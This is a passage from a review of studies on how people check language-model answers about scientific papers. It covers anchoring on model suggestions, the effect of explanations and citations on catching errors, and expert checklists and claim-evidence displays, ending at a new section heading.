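In most of these workflows, the model answers first and a person reacts. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that this order undermines the review. People who see an answer before forming their own opinion tend to move towards it (anchoring), and under time pressure they may approve almost anything. Dietz also opposes having people label everything unaided, because they get tired, overlook details and change their standards.

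Dietz proposes that an expert instead list what a good answer should contain, as short items called nuggets. The language model may tidy a nugget's wording and search for it in many answers, but it may not propose one. For the leaflet paper, an expert might write "a figure for agreement" and "which ratings the figure covers". The answer "yes, kappa was 0.58" would then fail on the second item, however convincing it sounded. Dietz describes a prototype but reports no experiment. The experts read machine-written answers while they choose their nuggets, which Dietz acknowledges could bias them.

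Large evaluations often work the other way round. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly test of search systems for which the US standards agency NIST supplies human assessors. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) describes one of its scoring methods as "fully manual", but that method uses "post-edited nuggets", so the assessors edited an existing list instead of writing their own.

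#### Evidence of anchoring

People can anchor very strongly on a model's labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 online workers, most of whom labelled the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if three of them chose it. Without suggestions, majorities chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had picked. When the workers saw GPT-4's labels, the share rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The number of excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions did not save any time.

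The same GPT-4 labels had an F1 score of 0.47 against labels from people working unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. This shows that labels people make after seeing a model's suggestions are a poor reference standard for evaluating that model. It doesn't prove that the suggestions made people's labels worse, because themes in a conversation are a matter of interpretation.

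In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave 150 people in Spain three court cases with witness statements. Each case had a right answer, and the advice from a fictitious AI was wrong in the third. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the advice, 66% got it right, against 37% of those who had already seen it. This supports Dietz, but the first group then saw the advice too and had to confirm or change their judgment. Only 43% of them were right after doing so, not reliably more than the 34% in the other group at the same step. Few people in either group accepted the wrong advice outright, and more moved to a "medium" probability of guilt. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no lasting benefit from judging first.

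A team reviewing papers should save the reviewer's first judgment, because overwriting it with the final answer may lose the benefit of judging first.

#### The case for letting the model go first

Anchoring is harmful when the model is wrong but useful when it is right. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI's conclusions from the start, and the others saw them only after recording their own. The second group then changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Judging first made them less likely to adopt the AI's correct answers as well as its mistakes.

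The researchers looked separately at the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least. When the AI was right, the radiologists who had seen its conclusions from the start were right 96% of the time, against 94% for the others. When it was wrong, they were right 62% of the time, against 66%. If the AI is right a share *a* of the time, showing its answer first gives better results when

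$$0.96a + 0.62(1-a) > 0.94a + 0.66(1-a)$$

which is true when *a* is above two thirds. The differences are within the margin of error, so nobody should use two thirds as a rule. But the calculation shows why a better model strengthens the case for model-first review. Most of the recent models in the extraction tests are well above that level on facts that a paper states, and some are below it on questions of judgment.

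Expertise may explain why the radiologists kept their first answers when the people judging court cases did not. The screens may also have mattered, because the radiologists' own answers stood unless they changed them, whereas Agudo and colleagues made the AI's assessment the default by asking people to confirm or change it.

People also make mistakes that a model's answer can expose. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supports a sentence. Assessors who worked from scratch matched GPT-4o's label 56% of the time, and those who saw its label first matched it 72% of the time. The two sets of judgments covered different topics, so anchoring may not explain the whole increase.

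Another person then re-judged 537 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the NIST assessor about a third. Some assessors had marked a sentence as unsupported when the support was in the middle or at the end of the passage. So part of the shift towards GPT-4o's labels may have been people correcting their own oversights. However, only one person did this check, and it left out cases where the assessor and GPT-4o had agreed on the wrong label.

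#### Keeping both judgments

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier experiments similarly, reporting that people who see the AI's recommendation first are faster and more confident, while people who decide first rely less on its mistakes. A team can get some of both benefits by using the model as a second reader. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), who labelled what short texts reveal about their speakers, saw the model's labels only after making their own. The model found examples they had missed, such as an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian", which suggests a vegetarian speaker. Agudo and colleagues suggest having another person settle disagreements, because the first person may defer to the model.

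*Double Triangle Annotation* shows reviewers conflicting answers from two models. This is another way to weaken anchoring, because reviewers have no single suggestion to accept, but it doesn't help when both models give the same wrong answer.

Reviewers who judge a paper before seeing the model's answer have to read the paper themselves, and for a thousand papers that is most of the work the model was supposed to save. A team can still do this for a random sample and have reviewers start from the model's answers for the rest. If other reviewers check the model's answers for the sampled papers in the usual way, the team can use the independent judgments as a reference standard for estimating *e*, *c* and *f*.

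## How explanations and citations change the reviewer's verdict

Reviewers who start from the model's answer need something to check it against. They may get the whole PDF, a few passages from it, a list of sources, or an explanation from the model. An explanation is the quickest to read, but in most experiments it also makes people more likely to accept the answer, often even when it is wrong.

### Three ways of checking extracted answers

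The experiment closest to reviewing answers about papers comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) paid 162 members of the American public to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The five answers for each article covered where the study took place, which digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and participants marked each one correct or incorrect.

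The team randomly assigned people to three groups of 54. Only one group could read the full article, which they could open and search as a PDF. Another saw three paragraphs from it, which the team selected with BM25, a standard formula that ranks text by the words it shares with a query. The third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

| | Full PDF | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
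| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False veto rate (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow from the two above them. Let *A* be the share of judgments that were correct and *P* the share of answers accepted. With 30% of answers wrong, a catch rate of *c* and a false veto rate of *f*,

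$$A = 0.7(1-f) + 0.3c \qquad P = 0.7(1-f) + 0.3(1-c)$$

Subtracting the expression for *P* from the expression for *A* gives *A* − *P* = 0.6*c* − 0.3. Solving for *c* in the explanation group gives (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 41%.

Explanations saved 20 seconds an answer, but the explanation group caught only about half as many wrong answers as the passage group. The differences in overall accuracy were still small enough to be chance, because the explanation group rejected hardly any correct answers.

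That matters when the review is meant to find errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, reviewers reject answers at the rates in the table, and nobody replaces the rejected answers. The residual error would be 3.1% with the PDF, 2.5% with passages and 6.3% with explanations. But reviewers would also reject about 143 correct answers with passages, compared with 17 with explanations. Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected answers when the three paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm them.

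The differences between groups also depended on the kind of answer. The three groups were about equally accurate on locations and technologies, which are short. The explanation group was less accurate than the PDF group on threats, findings and recommendations, where checking an answer meant combining information from several parts of the article. This comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

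People in the explanation group rated the AI that had produced the answers as more trustworthy (5.4 out of 7) than people in the PDF group (4.1) or the passages group (4.3) did. They did not rate the explanations themselves as more trustworthy than the other groups rated the PDF or the passages.

#### How far the result carries over

The participants were not scientists, and they read news articles from *The Conversation*, a website where researchers write for the public. Professional curators would know where to look in a paper and might care more about getting the record right.

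The errors were also artificial. The team's model had answered all 15 questions correctly, so the team asked it for "plausible but incorrect answers" and edited the results. One of these answers placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. Someone with the article open will probably notice that sooner than a missing range or a number from the wrong table row, which are more typical of real extraction errors.

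The biggest problem is how the team produced the explanations. Its prompt told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. Participants read that "a different AI will check the answer", but the same small open model, GPT-OSS:20B, had written both the answers and the explanations. People would reasonably give more weight to an independent check than to a defence of the answer, so that description probably caused some of the overreliance.

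The model sometimes failed to follow the prompt and explained why a wrong answer was wrong. The team kept these explanations, and without them the catch rate would probably have been even lower than 41%. It would probably have been higher if the prompt had asked for a real check. The experiment is still relevant to ordinary use, because the rationale a model attaches to its own answer is usually an argument for that answer.

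### An earlier test with the model's own mistakes

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of planted errors. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool other players.

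For each claim, GPT-3.5 used ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia to decide whether the claim was true and to explain why. It was right 78% of the time. People who read its explanations judged 74% of claims correctly and took 1.01 minutes per claim. People who read the ten paragraphs instead judged 73% correctly and took 2.53 minutes. Without any help, people got 59% right.

The averages again hide a large difference between the claims that GPT-3.5 judged correctly and those it got wrong. The table splits the claims this way for every group, including those who never saw GPT-3.5's verdict.

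| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| An explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and an explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the model was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have become suspicious and slowed down. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the retrieved passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

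The model alone, at 78%, also did slightly better than the people who read its explanations. They rejected some of its correct verdicts, mostly because they guessed or relied on something they believed they already knew. One person remembered a tour of Alcatraz and accepted a false claim about the prison's music room.

### When explanations give higher overall accuracy

These figures can show how good a model has to be before explanations beat passages. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are right. Explanations give higher overall accuracy when

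$$0.87p + 0.35(1-p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1-p)$$

This simplifies to 0.08*p* > 0.19(1 − *p*), which is true when *p* is above 0.19 / 0.27, or about 70%. GPT-3.5 was only a little above that level, which is why the two groups finished close together.

A better model increases the overall advantage of explanations but does not help readers catch its remaining mistakes. If a model judges 1,000 claims and gets 950 right, readers with explanations would wrongly reject about 124 of its correct verdicts and accept about 33 of its 50 errors, for a total of about 156 mistakes after rounding. Readers with passages would make about 223 mistakes, wrongly rejecting about 200 correct verdicts but accepting only 23 errors. Explanations would therefore lead to far fewer mistakes overall but leave about 40% more of the model's errors uncorrected. That 40% difference would hold however good the model is, as long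 as readers still accept 65% of its errors with explanations and 46% with passages.

Most of the recent models in the extraction tests are right more than 70% of the time on facts a paper states. For such facts, by this calculation, explanations are better if a survey author only wants as many correct entries as possible. Passages are better if the reviewer is there to catch the model's mistakes, or if those mistakes all push the result in one direction. For example, a model that keeps missing appendices will make practices look rarer than they are.

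The result is similar in the CSIRO experiment. Given its catch rates and false veto rates, reviewers would be more accurate with explanations than with passages if the model were right more than about 74% of the time, and more accurate than with the full PDF if it were right more than about 82% of the time. The experiment set the model's accuracy at 70%, below both thresholds, and the explanation group had the lowest average accuracy.

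The 70% threshold is imprecise because it depends on small differences between small groups. If people with passages had been right 84% of the time instead of 79% when the model was right, the break-even point would be 86%. The calculation also assumes that people would respond to a better model in the same way, which may not be true. A better model's remaining errors could be harder to spot, and people who have seen it get many answers right may check less closely. Either effect would lower the 35% and raise the break-even point.

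### Adding sources to the answer

Many systems give links or references along with an explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links separately and together. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered half of the questions wrongly. Some of its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

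| What came with the answer | People's accuracy when Theta was right | People's accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Accuracy on the wrong answers is so low partly because the team chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Theta's wrong answers therefore tended to sound more plausible than its right ones.

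Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that benefit, and people's accuracy when Theta was wrong fell from 31.8% to 23.1%.

Adding an explanation to the sources raised accuracy by 6.5 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when Theta was wrong, so it would raise overall accuracy if Theta were right more than about 57% of the time. Kim and colleagues warn that giving sources alone could reduce overall accuracy when the model is much more accurate than its users.

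The sources helped even though few people read them. When links were available, people opened at least one only about a quarter of the time, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. On Theta's wrong answers, people who opened a link were right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Since people chose whether to click, those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

These sources were close to a best case. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and the team found that all of them were real and relevant and that most led to accurate information.

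#### Citations that have nothing to do with the answer

Citations can raise trust for reasons largely unrelated to their content. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. It replied with text from ChatGPT and zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the program replaced the relevant links with links from other people's questions. Participants rated how much they trusted each answer from 1 to 10.

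Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The evidence that this increase held "even when the citations were random" is weaker than the abstract suggests. In the paper's regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but the gain was 0.27 points smaller when they were random. That leaves a gain of about 0.13 points for random citations, and the paper does not test whether it differs from zero. The regression also treats ten ratings from the same person as if they came from ten people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

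In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who checked a random citation trusted the answer no more than people trusted answers without citations. But participants checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, about 10%, and a "check" just meant holding the mouse over the link to see its address. The experiment gives stronger evidence that people usually don't check citations, so an irrelevant one has a good chance of going unnoticed. It measured trust, not accuracy, so it can't show how many wrong answers people accepted because of a citation.

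A reviewer could make the same mistake with the leaflet paper if the model answered "yes" and cited Section 4, which exists but gives no figure for agreement.

### Why a fluent reason is not independent evidence

Suppose the model adds this explanation to its "yes": "The authors compared the annotators' ratings and resolved the differences, which shows that they assessed agreement." Like the citation, this explanation confuses resolving differences with measuring agreement, though it sounds reasonable and draws on a real sentence in the paper. If the search failed to retrieve Appendix B, neither the answer nor the explanation could use the kappa reported there.

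When a model explains its own answer, it normally works from the same text with the same misunderstandings, so the explanation is unlikely to correct a wrong answer. In the Wikipedia experiment, GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 80% of the time when the ten retrieved paragraphs contained all the evidence needed, and 68% of the time when they did not. Readers who saw only the explanation could not tell which claims had incomplete evidence.

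Explanations would still be informative if the model defended right answers better than wrong ones. Let *a* be the chance that it writes a convincing explanation for a right answer, and *b* the chance that it writes one for a wrong answer. After reading a convincing explanation, the probability that the answer is right is

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{convincing}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

If *p* is 85%, *a* is 90% and *b* is 30%, the probability rises to 94%. If *b* is also 90%, the probability stays at 85%, and the reader has learned nothing about whether the answer is right but may still feel more certain.

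In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. When responses included an explanation but no sources, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. The team had produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. People don't normally ask a model to defend an answer they know is wrong, but the researchers say the explanations were similar to what ChatGPT wrote when they simply asked the question.

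They suggest that training contributes to the problem. Developers often train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model can learn to write explanations that people like whether or not it is right.

Quick readers can miss even basic mistakes. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass to find acceleration instead of dividing, and the wrong medical answer gave far too high a dose of a blood-pressure drug. Before learning whether the answer was right, people rated the accuracy of wrong answers at 3.63 out of 5 on average, and right ones at 3.78. Labels showing the chatbot's confidence or its sources had only small effects.

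#### Reasoning that comes before the answer

In some workflows, such as van der Kuil and colleagues', the model gives its reasoning before its answer. This may improve the answer, but the reader still has to judge text that the same model wrote.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how people respond to such reasoning in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates hard science and maths problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw the full reasoning the model generated before its answer, and others saw an explanation written afterwards or no explanation at all.

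Showing the model's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 75%, but acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54%. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers to 74% and of wrong ones to 58%. With only 25 people in each group, that four-point change could easily be chance. The abstract says that reasoning and explanations increase acceptance of the model's answers "regardless of their correctness", but the results for full reasoning don't support this.

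People's responses after each problem give a better reason for caution. When they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted that answer 87% of the time, and 44% of those accepted answers were wrong.

#### What a passage adds

A retrieved passage comes from the paper's authors. If the software copies it directly, the model cannot change its wording to fit the answer, so the reviewer has evidence that does not depend on the model's reading of the paper.

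The passage can still mislead, because the search in the CSIRO experiment used the AI's answer as part of its query and so favoured paragraphs that shared words with that answer. A search like this could find the sentence that seems to support a wrong answer and miss the one that refutes it. But it could not write a paragraph placing the Scottish study in Canada, as a model told to defend "Alberta" could.

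### When an explanation does help

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that explanations rarely make people and AI more accurate together, because they do not help people verify the answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) takes up their argument and proposes a way to measure whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. It reports that making errors easier to verify requires outside information suited to the subject. In a few cases, however, the explanation itself gives the reader something to check.

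#### It contradicts the answer

A wrong answer sometimes comes with details that refute it. In Si and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 labeled as false the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, even though its explanation gave Osterville, Massachusetts, as his place of death and the Bronx as his place of burial. Contradictions of this kind made up 41% of the reasons people gave when they correctly overruled a wrong explanation.

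Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations also contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. When a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself, people still accepted the answer 70% of the time. They were right the other 30% of the time, compared with 17% when the explanation was consistent. The questions with contradictory explanations may have been easier for other reasons.

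It helps to ask models for details instead of general assurances, because details can contradict each other. If a model writes that the leaflet paper "reports agreement for all 200 leaflets, with a mean kappa of 0.58 on the 50 practice leaflets", an attentive reviewer can see that something is wrong before opening the paper, because the kappa is for the practice leaflets and not for all 200. "The authors carefully assessed agreement" contains no details to compare. But the absence of a contradiction is only weak evidence that an answer is right, and if newer models contradict themselves less often, reviewers will have fewer of these clues.

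#### It argues both sides

Si and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 argue that each claim was true and, separately, that it was false. People who saw both arguments were right 56% of the time on claims the model had gotten wrong, up from 35% with a single explanation. But their accuracy on claims the model had gotten right fell from 87% to 73%. By these figures, a single explanation gives better overall accuracy when the model is right more than 60% of the time. People shown passages did about as well as those shown both arguments on the claims the model got wrong, and better on the rest.

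When asked to argue both for and against a claim, GPT-3.5 will invent support for the losing side. One false claim said that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The explanation in favour repeated that he ranked third, while the one against correctly said fifth. Readers without the source had to guess which to believe. Sometimes GPT-3.5 failed to argue the side it had been given, and both explanations reached the same conclusion, which readers often took as the answer. A model that is better at arguing either side would remove this clue.

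Palod and colleagues also tested two-sided explanations, and call them the only kind that genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People accepted 47% of wrong answers with two-sided explanations, compared with 58% with one-sided ones, but they also accepted fewer right answers, 68% compared with 74%. The break-even point is therefore about 64%, close to the figure from GPT-3.5. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so even the 11-point difference on wrong answers could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with two-sided explanations, the same as when people saw the model's full reasoning.

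When reviewers check answers about papers, two-sided explanations make the most sense for questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether a paper uses a concept or only mentions it. For simple facts, they would mostly give reviewers reasons to doubt correct answers.

#### The reader can test each step

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. With only the AI's prediction, people answered correctly 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. Adding the explanation raised these figures to 89.2% and 47.5%, and raised overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. Explanations from human experts helped much less.

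The type of test probably explains some of this. An LSAT question normally contains the text needed to answer it, so people can check each step of an explanation against that text. Reviewers in the CSIRO explanation group had no article to check the explanation against. A reviewer with the relevant page open is more like someone taking the LSAT.

#### It leads to a passage that people will read

Explanations may do less harm when the evidence is easy to reach. In a smaller experiment earlier in 2026, reported in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues showed 208 online workers an AI's verdict on eight claims, along with two documents that the workers could open on the same screen. The workers then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. They used wrong verdicts 39% of the time when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32% when they saw an explanation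 of the AI's uncertainty, and 36% with no explanation. Those differences were not statistically reliable.

Almost everyone opened some of the evidence, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. That is far more often than in Kim and colleagues' study, where participants opened a link in about a quarter of cases. Putting the text on the same screen probably helped, though the task may have mattered too. "Do more research" is an easy choice for someone who is unsure, but a reviewer with hundreds of papers left may not feel free to choose it.

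People still opened all the evidence less often when they had an explanation (55% to 57% of the time) than when they didn't (83%). Skipping evidence did not noticeably hurt them on two short documents, but in a long paper they could skip the passage that matters.

Showing passages and an explanation together does not fully solve the problem. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, when the model was wrong, people who saw both were right 43% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw only the explanation and 54% for those who saw only the passages. The groups were too small to establish either difference. People took 2.7 minutes per claim with both, slightly longer than with passages alone, so adding the explanation did not save reading time.

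An explanation is better used to direct the reviewer to the sentence that would settle the question. The people Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed for the larger study preferred excerpts tied to specific claims over bare links, because excerpts took less effort to check. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that pairs claims with evidence for questions about papers. Kim and colleagues suggest putting sources above the explanation, so that people see the evidence before the model's argument for its answer. For the leaflet paper, the reviewer would see the sentence about the 50 practice leaflets before the model's "yes".

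## Which errors experts notice, and whether they act on them

Most participants in the experiments on explanations knew little about the subject. Scientists should be much better at reviewing answers about their own papers, because they already know what the papers contain. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had NASA scientists judge a model's answers about papers the scientists had written. The scientists noticed when the model got the science wrong, but few noticed made-up details in its references.

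### Scientists judging answers about their own papers

The team first built a list of errors. Two scientists on the team wrote 68 questions about nine of their own papers, which covered aircraft noise and ways to test materials without damaging them. The team's retrieval system answered the questions, and the scientists commented on every answer. The team used these comments to define 20 kinds of error in seven groups: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, poor synthesis across papers, formatting problems and system failures.

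In one case, the model was asked how engineers had tested a set of microphones before putting it into use, and it described one test accurately. But the paper's author knew that the main test had come earlier and had taught the engineers most of what they learned. The model's developer labelled the answer as missing crucial information, but only the author recognised that it got the order of events wrong.

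Ten other scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then tested the list. Each chose three of their own papers, wrote 12 questions about them, and read the answers for the first time in a two-hour session while thinking aloud. They first pointed out whatever seemed wrong, then used a checklist based on the list of errors. The checklist had 34 questions according to the paper's text, but only 31 appear in its appendix.

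The table shows how many of the ten scientists noticed some of these errors.

| Error in the answer | Reading freely | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right in outline but wrong in detail | 8 | 2 |
| Misses the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstands the question | 8 | 1 |
| Invents or wrongly defines a term | 1 | 0 |
| Invents a number | 1 | 0 |
| Invents a page, section, table or figure number | 1 | 2 |
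| Invents citation details | 1 | 8 |

The last column seems to count only new finds. All ten scientists had already noticed misinterpretations, so the zero in that row doesn't mean the checklist made them less observant.

Authors checking answers about their own papers were good at catching errors that other reviewers would struggle to find. One answer included the false claim that the paper gave no specific numerical results. The paper's author knew they were in a table on page 8, but another reviewer might have had to search the whole paper. Another scientist asked how diffractive optics, which bend light with fine surface patterns, are made. The answer covered their properties and uses instead. "None of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked," the scientist said. A reviewer who only checked each sentence against the paper could have passed that answer.

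The model sometimes gave a full reference with made-up authors, journal or DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication). All ten scientists compared answers with their papers and were strict about numbers and tables, but only one deliberately checked whether the references were correct. A scientist could also find such an error by luck, as when one spotted a mistake in their own name.

With the checklist, eight scientists found invented citation details according to the paper's table, but only five according to its text. The paper does not explain the difference. One scientist noticed such an error unprompted, so either figure is a large increase.

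### How much the checklist helped

Everyone used the checklist on their second reading of the answers, so some of the gain may have come from reading them twice. A group that read the answers twice without the checklist would have shown how much.

The other rows of the table give some reason to credit the checklist. If a second look were enough, the scientists should also have found more of the other errors that few had noticed at first. But nobody newly noticed an invented term or number, and no more than three scientists newly noticed any other error on the full list, apart from the general entry for hallucinations. However, invented references may have been more common than the other errors, and so easier to find on a second reading.

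The checklist also asked "is all of the information in the citation correct?" and listed details to check, including author names, year, title and DOI. The scientists were able to make this comparison. The two who helped build the error list had found many invented references, as well as citations of page 13 in a ten-page article and table 19 in a paper with four tables. These two were looking for errors and had to comment on every answer.

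With only ten scientists, the numbers are very uncertain. If one of the ten notices an error, the true share among similar scientists could be as high as about 45%. The table also counts people rather than errors, so someone who noticed one misinterpretation in 12 answers counts the same as someone who noticed five. Nobody made an independent list of the errors in the 120 answers, so the study can't give a catch rate, and any error that the scientists missed both times is missing from the results.

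The answers came from Mixtral-8x7B, an open model released in 2023. Newer models seem to invent much less when they have the paper, so reviewers today should see fewer of these errors. They wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of them, though, and may be even less inclined to check references if the last hundred were correct.

Most reviewers also know much less about the papers than these scientists did. Somebody surveying a thousand papers may know the field well without having read most of them. One of the scientists worried that such readers would not notice when the model had ignored an important section. Unaided human reviewers are therefore unlikely to do much better than these scientists did at catching misinterpretations and omissions.

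### Showing which claims have support

A system could mark the doubtful parts of each answer instead of giving reviewers a checklist. *PaperTrail* describes a display that some of the same researchers built for this purpose.

Before anyone asks a question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro goes through each paper one paragraph at a time and lists its claims, each short enough to check separately. The program then collects possible evidence for each claim by taking sentences from the paper whose cosine similarity to the claim is above 0.75, plus the sentences on either side.

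The model answers a user's question from the papers, and a separate request splits the answer into claims and evidence. The program selects the claims from the papers that are most similar to the question, and the model keeps the relevant ones. The model then pairs each claim in the answer with a claim from the papers that means the same thing. Finally, the program compares the answer's evidence with the evidence from the papers, and flags the answer's evidence as possibly unsupported if the similarity is below 0.55.

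The reviewer sees the paper's claims on coloured cards, teal if the answer includes them and red if it leaves them out. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers. Suppose the model answers "yes, kappa was 0.58" about the leaflet paper, and the program has stored three relevant claims: that kappa was 0.58, that it came from 50 practice leaflets, and that the annotators settled their differences by discussion. The bar would show one claim out of three, and the reviewer could read about the practice round on a red card.

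That only works if the program divides the paper's claims correctly. If it had stored "kappa was 0.58 on 50 practice leaflets" as a single claim, the model might pair it with "kappa was 0.58" and show it in teal, which would reassure the reviewer instead of warning them. The similarity cutoff might not help, because a sentence about 50 practice leaflets is very close in topic to one about 200 leaflets.

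The team tested claim extraction on 50 biomedical abstracts, and it recovered 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked. The team did not report a similar test of the matching step, which determines the colours.

### Less trust, but no more editing

In the user study, 26 NASA researchers each edited two Gemini-written drafts of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against possible criticism. The researchers were unfamiliar with the papers and had about 20 minutes for each draft. They edited one draft with the claim display and the other with ordinary citations, which they could click to see the source text. The team varied which display came first.

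| Average score | Ordinary citations | Claim display | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.44 | 0.015 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | −0.23 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.14 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.52 | 0.026 |

The effect sizes for trust and confidence are in standard deviations, so trust fell by a little less than half a standard deviation. The other two effect sizes are rank-based, on a scale from −1 to 1, and can't be compared directly with the first two. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the display had no effect, so the drop in trust is probably real, while the small change in editing could easily be chance.

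*PaperTrail* attributes the lower trust to the claim display's detailed information, but irritation may explain part of it. People found the display harder to use, and some complained about clutter and slow answers, which took about 90 seconds on average. With both displays, people who gave lower usability scores also tended to trust the model less. Lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement, because nobody counted the errors in the drafts or the model's answers to establish how much trust the model deserved.

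#### Why edit distance does not count corrections

The similarity score, which the researchers call reliance, comes from an edit distance. The program removes common words such as "the" but keeps negations, and reduces the remaining words to their basic forms. It then counts how many words a person would have to add, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version:

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of word edits}}{\text{number of words in the longer version}}$$

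A score of 1 means no changes. Suppose a draft about the leaflet paper has 150 words left after this preparation, and it reports a kappa of 0.58 for "200 leaflets". One editor corrects this to "50 practice leaflets", replacing one word and adding another, so the score is 1 − 2/151, or 0.99. Another editor misses the error but replaces 40 words with synonyms to improve the style. That score is 1 − 40/150, or 0.73, so the second editor seems to have relied on the model much less.

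The study therefore can't show whether people corrected more errors with the claim display. They may have made better edits without making more of them. They may also have sensibly left sentences alone because the display showed that the papers supported them. The researchers acknowledge that they did not assess the quality of the edited texts. The result is also an imprecise measure of how much people edited, because scores varied so much from person to person that the study could easily have missed a real change of 0.1.

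The participants' comments suggest that some had doubts but did not act on them. More than half mentioned the time limit. One "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another did not believe everything the model wrote but considered it "close enough to complete the task at hand". The participants had no stake in the drafts, and might have been more careful with text for their own papers.

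### A study that graded the corrections

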